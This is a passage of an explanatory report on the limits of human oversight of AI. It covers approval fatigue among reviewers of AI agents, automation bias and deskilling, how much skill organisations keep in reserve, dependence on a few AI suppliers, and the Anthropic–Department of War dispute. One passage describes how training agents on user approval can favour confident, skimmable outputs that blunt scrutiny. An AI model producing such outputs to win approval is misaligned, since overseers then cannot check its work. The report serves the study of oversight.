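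This argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When a machine rarely needs help, its operator moves from doing the work to watching it. Watching erodes situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what it implies. An agent makes this worse because it produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its overseer resorts to shortcuts. In one cited study, experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. When something unusual goes wrong, the overseer must step in with an out-of-date picture of the situation. Over time, the overseer's skill at the work itself may fade as well.

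Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals of user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make scrutiny less likely. This happens whenever developers reward approval as a substitute for correctness, even if nobody intends it.

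The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about approval fatigue with Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, a figure as ambiguous as the later 97%. Their evidence for the loss of situation awareness comes from earlier research on automation and from developers' own accounts, including a complaint that approving an agent's steps is "stultifying". They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. Anthropic's experiment with testers supports their argument better, because the testers became less vigilant as approvals accumulated. However, the experiment measured this decline within one session, and rest might reverse it.

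One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already under way. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned where to look, but interruption counts alone don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

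### Policies that assume capable overseers

Many governments rely on human overseers as their main safeguard against bad automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assumed an ability to catch errors that people mostly lack. He argues that the promise of a human check can also make a faulty system seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a tool it could not otherwise have justified. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline official who approved the decision.

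Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied on judges to use their discretion. These safeguards help only if judges can tell when to discount the score and by how much, and a warning does not give them that ability.

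The experiments support Green's doubts, but they don't show that human review is worthless. Even when a harsh mark was attributed to AI, the Greek teachers removed nearly half of the error on average. That could justify keeping reviewers, but not adopting a system that is safe only if they catch nearly every error. The same difficulty applies to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

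Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It could then adopt the system only if the public approved that justification through a democratic process. Testing the oversight is practical, because an agency could give its own officers cases with known errors and count how many they correct. The test would need a normal workload, since a short trial with alert volunteers would overstate how well officers perform on the job.

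### Which remedies work

The best-tested remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, and the results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the third case. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the advice reached the correct verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the advice first.

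The benefit largely disappeared once the first group saw the wrong advice and could revise their verdicts. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for people who had seen the advice from the start, and the difference was not significant. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Many more chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong advice often made people unsure where they would otherwise have been correct.

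This suggests that an office could record the officer's first judgement and send any disagreement with the AI to a second person, so that the officer cannot quietly revise her view. But it should not discard the AI's advice, because people who saw correct advice first did better than those who judged alone.

Other research on forcing people to think before they accept an answer has also had mixed results. In one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations, according to the review of earlier studies in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three such measures failed in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The most effective measures also tend to be the most frustrating to use, according to *An Experimental Comparison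 of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), so a busy office has a reason to switch them off.

Planted errors can measure how well people check an agent's work, but there is little evidence that they make people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different duties or retraining. Anthropic's dangerous commands were planted errors, and they exposed a weakness that approval rates could not. Managers could also use the data for workplace surveillance, and officers who know they are scored on planted errors may learn to spot those errors and few others.

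Less evidence supports rotating reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving reviewers between tasks, sharing long shifts and enforcing breaks, but did not test these measures. The decline among Anthropic's testers is a reason to expect some benefit. It also suggests the benefit would be limited, because fully restoring their attention would only have brought their catch rate back to about 17%.

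Reviewing fewer actions more closely can, in principle, stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose 1,000 actions a day include 10 dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 and catches a fifth of the dangerous ones stops 2. If a filter instead sends her 50 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and she has time to catch three-quarters of those, she stops 6. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and similarly finds that sending everything to a person can be less safe than sending a selection. The result depends on whether the reviewer uses the extra time to look harder, which modellers have to assume.

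In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these seven. Those who saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven, blocked 54%. Another group set rules in advance and then answered 10.9 requests on average, but blocked only 40%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and when asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

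Fewer requests therefore did not make people more careful. However, Yan's sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, and some of the people who set rules joined later without random assignment. What people review may matter more than how many reviews they do. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can compare a plan with their own aims, although they may reject it as a poor design without having noticed any danger.

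Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from the user. In August 2026 it began making an automated check the default in Claude Code, after the check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check suits questions with a fairly clear answer, such as whether a command would erase a database. But deciding whether a claimant's lodger is really a partner takes judgement. If a second AI system approves the decision to stop the payment, the claimant may be the first person to look at that decision.

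## How organisations lose the skill to take a role back

A benefits office that lets one AI system decide claims and another check them may still plan for its officers to take over if something goes wrong. The plan depends on the office's fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures that can perform or check a role when the AI is unavailable or wrong. This capacity can decline for years, unlike momentary inattention, which a rest may cure. The decline is easy to miss because nobody uses the capacity until the AI fails.

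### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper Mitchell and colleagues extended to AI agents, also described how automation erodes skill in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they cannot automate, including taking over when the automatic control fails. Taking over requires practice, which operators no longer get once the process is automated. A once experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and unable to tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from her own adjustment. She also has to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual.

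Knowledge fades as well. People easily recall only what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, an article on medical AI, calls the loss of an existing ability "deskilling" and the failure to develop one "never-skilling". A refresher course may be enough for a deskilled officer, but not for one who never learned the skill.

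"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. If an AI agent fails only once every five years, its supervisors don't get the practice that weekly failures would give them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Direct evidence that AI causes deskilling is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The clinics used the system only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from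 AI-free days in the three months afterwards.

The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This observational comparison cannot prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed when the clinics introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. Detection fell most at the clinics where it had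 been highest, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

The fall is harder to interpret because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. Randomised trials had found that such systems raise detection, so either the doctors' own contribution had fallen by more than the AI could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

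Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have lost concentration rather than skill. A doctor who is used to a machine marking growths may search less carefully on a day without it. A Norwegian trial is consistent with such a temporary effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

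The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors work without AI again. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss. Its less experienced doctors also gained months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues have since described the Polish study as a way of generating hypotheses.

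### Pilots and new programmers

Aviation has a longer record of skill fading under automation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, review simulator research in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Another study, of 126 randomly chosen pilots, found that recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. This evidence is also observational, but it is a warning for offices and courts, where nearly all the skills needed are thinking skills.

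In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and could not easily tell how often they practised it.

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a code library none of them knew. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution, but they did not finish significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill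 these programmers would need to supervise an AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But these groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

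The experiment measured learning over only about an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar short-term effect in randomised trials with 1,222 people. Participants who had used AI for tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension did worse without it and were more likely to give up. If the same happens to trainees at work, they may not develop the skills to become an office's future reviewers, even while its experienced staff keep theirs.

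### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, modelled an organisation that uses both an automated checker and trained staff to catch errors. Staff skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. Skill is useful even while the checker works, because staff add evidence of their own. But a very good checker leaves few errors for them to catch, so the organisation gains little from more skill and spends less on it. Staff are then less able to catch errors when the checker fails.

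In the model, the probability of detecting an error depends on the total evidence available:

Detection = Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645)

B is the evidence that someone without special training would have, K is the staff's skill, and C is the checker's evidence, which drops to zero when the checker fails. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the bell curve. The constant 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% of sound cases. Gan and Gan's example compares two checkers after each has worked for a long time without interruption.

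| | Weaker checker | Better checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without special training (B) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Staff skill the organisation keeps (K) | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Checker's evidence while it works (C) | 2.25 | 16 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the better checker, the evidence totals 16.73. Subtracting 1.645 from its square root, 4.09, gives 2.445, which corresponds to a detection rate of 99.3%. When the checker fails, the evidence falls to 0.73. The same calculation then gives −0.79, which corresponds to a detection rate of 21.5%, not far above the 12.6% that people without special training would detect.

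The organisation lets skill fall so low because, under the formula, extra skill adds little to detection while the better checker is working. Starting from 0.48, one more unit of skill would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5% with the better checker, compared with 53% to 64% with the weaker one.

The organisation in this example loses skill even though it foresees the loss and bears all the damage from errors. Buying the better checker helps it on average, reducing the share of errors it misses over the long run from 15.0% to 8.8%. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3% instead of 23.0%. An organisation that passes damage on to others, like the firms that dropped review in the two-firm example, keeps even less skill. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation detects 50% of errors at the start of an interruption if it bears all the damage, and 23% if it bears 30% of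 the damage.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate any real organisation's risk. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and an organisation using one might train its staff more. The quick recovery in the table is also optimistic, because the example assumes training takes effect in the next period.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

When training takes longer, an organisation needs more skill at the start of an interruption than the work requires. Suppose the work requires a skill stock of 1, a tenth of the stock fades each period, and training begins when the checker fails but adds no skill until four periods later. Existing staff must handle the decisions at the start and in the next three periods. If they begin with a stock of 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 over those three periods, so they meet the requirement only at the start.

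To have 1 left after three losses, they must begin with 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 1 ÷ 0.729, which is 1.372. The general formula is:

S ≥ R ÷ q^(L − 1)

S is the starting stock, R is the skill required, q is the share that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. The exponent is one less than L because the first decision comes before any skill has faded. If training took eight periods, the starting stock would have to be 2.09. The same arithmetic applies when staff leave. If an office needs 100 competent officers throughout, loses a tenth of them each period and cannot replace them for four periods, it must start with 138.

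The reserve can be smaller if new staff are already in training, if working by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice, or if the checker returns sooner. An organisation can also accept more false alarms. In the example with the better checker, allowing staff to flag 20% of sound cases instead of 5% would raise detection at the start of the interruption from 21.5% to 50.6%. A benefits office that did this would delay many correct decisions for a second look.

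### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

A practice floor is a rule that requires people to perform a task by hand at a minimum frequency so that they stay competent. Existing US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots come close to this, but they count work on the job rather than time with the automation switched off.

US federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear power plant operators to perform the role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of the work under supervision before returning, according to Gan and Gan. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

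The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, a pilot who misses this minimum must requalify under a check pilot, with exercises that include an engine failure during takeoff and an instrument landing in the lowest permitted visibility.

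A required number of landings is easy to enforce, but meeting it is weak evidence that a pilot could diagnose a fault with the automation off. Gan and Gan would instead identify the errors that people must be able to catch, test whether people can catch them without the checker, and require enough practice to keep their scores high enough. They would keep the reactor rules' requirement that anyone who falls below the minimum return to work under supervision.

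### Floors for benefits officers, judges and traders

An equivalent for benefits officers would be to decide a random sample of claims from the original records, without seeing the agent's summary or answer. Suppose an office receives 96,000 claims a year. As in the earlier example, a claim takes 30 minutes by hand or 10 with the agent's help, and each officer works 1,600 hours a year. The office needs 30 officers without the agent and 10 with it. If officers decide 5% of claims by hand, the office needs 11 officers. Each then gets about 55 hours of unaided work a quarter, close to the reactor operators' minimum, and the office still needs 19 fewer officers than it would without the agent, instead of 20 fewer.

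Deciding claims by hand could also harm claimants. If officers get 10% of claims wrong and the agent gets 5% wrong, having officers decide 4,800 claims a year would add about 240 wrong decisions. The office could avoid many of these by running the agent on each claim after the officer has decided it and sending disagreements to a second officer. The comparison would also reveal some of the agent's errors.

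This floor maintains officers' skills but leaves too few officers to cover for the agent. If the agent failed, 11 officers working entirely by hand could decide only about 37% of the claims. The office would also need a list of former officers to call back, or a rule for paying urgent claimants provisionally and checking their claims later.

Judges could write a minimum number of judgments each year from the case file alone. If an AI draft normally saves two days, ten unaided judgments would take a judge 20 extra working days a year, and litigants would wait longer. A minimum for sitting judges would not be enough in the long run, because the lawyers who will replace them also need to learn to weigh evidence and write reasons. Judges also take many years to train, so the reserve formula implies a large margin.

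Traders need a different kind of practice because nobody can take over trades that a program makes in fractions of a second. Bainbridge argued that failures this fast need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Traders can practise valuing the firm's holdings, finding buyers and closing positions without the system after an automatic halt. Practising on a simulator would take staff time but would not put the firm's money at risk. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the exercises would have to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

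Any such floor would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Finished work does not show who cheated. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while differing in what they have learned. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found patterns consistent with supervised, AI-free contests selecting those who had kept practising. An office could use supervised tests in the same way, and would need them more than a log of hours.

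### Skills that need not be kept

People have given up many skills to earlier tools without much harm. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept that calculators weakened mental arithmetic, and that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code alone if the combined result with AI is better. In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort from spotting growths, which the AI marks, to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, and they recommend scheduled practice without it.

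Organisations can let many skills lapse, and keeping all of them would waste much of what delegation saves. They can safely lose a skill if nobody needs it to judge the tool's output and if, when the tool fails, a substitute is ready or the work can wait. Mental arithmetic meets both conditions, because a second calculator is cheap and can be used to check the first. Auditors, however, need their skills to judge whether their software's conclusions are sound. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software performed audit tasks less well than equally experienced peers.

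A benefits office could therefore let its officers forget how to search five databases or format a decision letter. But they would still need to be able to decide whether a claimant's lodger is really a partner, both to check the agent and to handle claims during an outage, since a claimant without income cannot wait months for the system to return.

Gan and Gan agree that the human reserve can be small, or even zero, if an organisation has a second checker that still works, can safely postpone decisions, or can bring in outside experts in time. A second AI system is a weaker safeguard if it depends on the same supplier as the first, and it does not help when the reason for taking a role back rules out AI altogether, such as a court ruling that people must decide benefit claims. After such a ruling, the office in the example would need 30 officers, and the 11 it had kept in practice would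 have to train the other 19.

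## How reliance on a few AI suppliers builds up

An office that needs 30 officers but has kept only 11 could still hire 19 more and switch off its AI agent, given enough money and time. The longer the agent runs, the more money and time this takes, because other things change around it besides staffing.

### From convenience to dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a whole economy comes to depend on AI. In this account, AI systems start with emails and routine administration, then take over projects, departments and finally supply chains too large for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up, so the dependence reinforces itself. People give up control without intending to, because each step saves time or money and seems sensible when they take it.

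The benefits office example shows how the cost of returning to manual work rises. Suppose the office's agent has a fault that will do €1 million of harm to claimants before the supplier corrects it. The office could prevent the harm by switching back. The costs in the table are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What has changed | Cost of returning to manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The agent drafts decisions alongside the old process | €0.1 million |
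| Redesign | The office has rebuilt its forms, databases and letters around the agent | €0.6 million |
| Staff cuts | Most officers have left, and the office would have to hire and train new ones | €1.8 million |
| Outside adjustment | Claims now take a day, so the government has abolished the emergency loans that covered a six-week wait | €2.5 million |

An office that counted all the harm would switch the agent off in the first two stages but tolerate the same fault in the last two. If the office bore only a fifth of the harm, €0.2 million, it would already tolerate the fault after the redesign.

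Other people's use of AI can further raise the cost of going back to deciding claims by hand. If claimants start using AI to prepare their claims and the number doubles to 192,000 a year, the office would need 60 officers to decide them by hand. It had 30 before it bought the agent, so restoring its old staff would provide only half the officers it needs.

### The comparison with the power grid

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that essential services and markets will eventually depend on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse. They compare AI to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". They make the comparison in one sentence, without measurements, so it needs testing.

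The comparison with electricity holds for the harm a sudden stop causes. A claimant who has never heard of the AI agent loses her income when it fails, just as a household loses heating in a blackout. But a society rarely has a reason to shut off its electricity, because electricity makes no decisions. An institution may need to stop an AI system that is running smoothly but making bad decisions, and these can continue for months because they are not as obvious as a blackout. It is therefore a bigger problem for AI than for the grid if switching it off does serious harm.

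Engineers have also spent decades preparing power grids for failure. Hospitals keep generators, and operators can disconnect one district to keep the rest of the grid running. An office that buys an AI service has no such protection unless it arranges its own.

The comparison with a town's grid is too pessimistic about reliance on any one supplier, though it fits reliance on AI as a whole better. An organisation can replace one AI model with another, as the US military did in 2026, whereas a town cannot replace its grid in six months.

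### What can go wrong when many institutions share a supplier

Few companies supply the leading models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share had been about half two years earlier, so customers were able to switch, but mostly among the same few companies. Many AI services also run on rented computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google held a little over 60% of that market in late 2025, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group.

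One danger of this concentration is that a single fault can affect many institutions at once. Suppose 100 benefits offices each have a 1% chance of losing their AI system in a given year. On average, one office a year loses its system, whether they use 100 separate systems or share one. But if the systems are separate, the other offices can usually lend staff to the one that lost its system, whereas offices that share a system all lose it together, about once a century, and can't help each other.

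An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 shows how far a fault in a shared system can spread. By Amazon's account, two automated processes that updated the same address records in its northern Virginia data centres fell out of sync. They left the record for a widely used database empty, so other software could not find the database. Engineers had to correct the record by hand and did so within about three hours, but the resulting failures lasted nearly fifteen hours in total. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority.

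The AI equivalent could be harder to notice. If an update led a model to treat lodgers as partners, every office using it would start making the same mistake on the same day, so comparing decisions between those offices would not reveal it.

A supplier can also gain leverage over its customers. It can raise prices, change its terms or retire a model they rely on. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that this market power could become political power, because AI is useful for almost any mental work and a few companies can sell it worldwide. These companies could then mount "the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by denying them access to AI. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it could happen only if rivals were unable to catch up cheaply.

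Concentration also gives governments leverage over suppliers. A government that wants to change how thousands of institutions use AI may need to pressure only one company, which it can do through regulation, its large purchases or threats to the company's other business.

### How far the US military relied on Claude

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, each had leverage over the other in their dispute. The most detailed public record of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version made for national security work. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

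Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official conceded in February that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses.

Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Both restrictions were only contractual, because the company could not see how the department used Claude or block a prohibited use.

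On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California, Rita Lin, later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

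Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on 3 March. Within days the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from all its systems.

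### How long replacement took

How quickly each agency complied is a rough measure of how much it depended on Claude. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Fortune reported that the military was still using it in the war against Iran in early March. Some agencies apparently didn't know how much they relied on it. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations told the court that contractors' workflows were in disarray and that some of what contractors sold to the government contained work produced with Claude.

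Predictions of how long the military would need to replace Claude varied widely. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Pentagon users warned that replacing Claude could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

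The move went faster than that. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that on 1 May the department signed agreements with seven other AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by 11 September, just after the 180 days had run out, officials expected to have all classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after Trump's order.

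The military therefore did depend on this one supplier, but only temporarily. The Pentagon could replace a supplier more easily than most institutions could, because it had a vast budget and several other suppliers wanted its business. The timetable also shows only when the work was due to move, not whether the new systems did it as well as the old ones. And because the department replaced AI with other AI, its experience is weak evidence of how long it would need to adapt to working without any.

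### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. The department had worked with Anthropic under the same two restrictions for two years, given it a high-level security clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it.

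The government had also changed its account of the risk. It first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it, so the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the opinion, reports that the majority accepted the argument about future versions, namely that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

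| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A law on military procurement dating from 2010 | A broader law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
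| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Unlawful | Acceptable, because the department needed to act quickly and heard Anthropic afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the conflict comes from the different definitions of risk, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts do disagree about the government's motive. In practice, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

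On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

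### Who should set limits on military use

The government's case rests on accountability and on certainty during operations. The president and Congress, unlike a company, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But if the military depends on a product, he argues, commanders can't be sure what they can do with it when the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, who wrote the case for the designation, said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception. If so, a company executive could have delayed an urgent operation.

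The department also said it had no interest in either prohibited use. Its spokesman pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This suggests that the restrictions would have had little effect on the military, and that the department was defending the principle that no supplier should have a veto.

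Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It defended one of its two restrictions by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. It defended the other, on surveillance, by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. The company repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if the restrictions did not suit it.

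Doubts about models' reliability are a good reason for caution now, but they would weaken as models improve, and the military can test the models itself. The argument about surveillance becomes stronger with better models. Still, a supplier's contract is a poor way to set a lasting limit, because it binds a government only while the supplier is willing to insist on it and is hard to replace. The Pentagon had signed up seven alternative suppliers within about two months. A lasting limit would have to come from legislators, who could apply it to every supplier.

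The government's argument supports choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. The appeals court also had a reason to let the department exclude Claude from contractors' military work, since checking every use would have been slow and uncertain. Neither point justifies barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

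### Remedies

Buying from several suppliers gives each of them less power over the buyer. It protects against an outage only if the second system is already connected, tested and running in different data centres from the first. It is less useful against errors, since different models may make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

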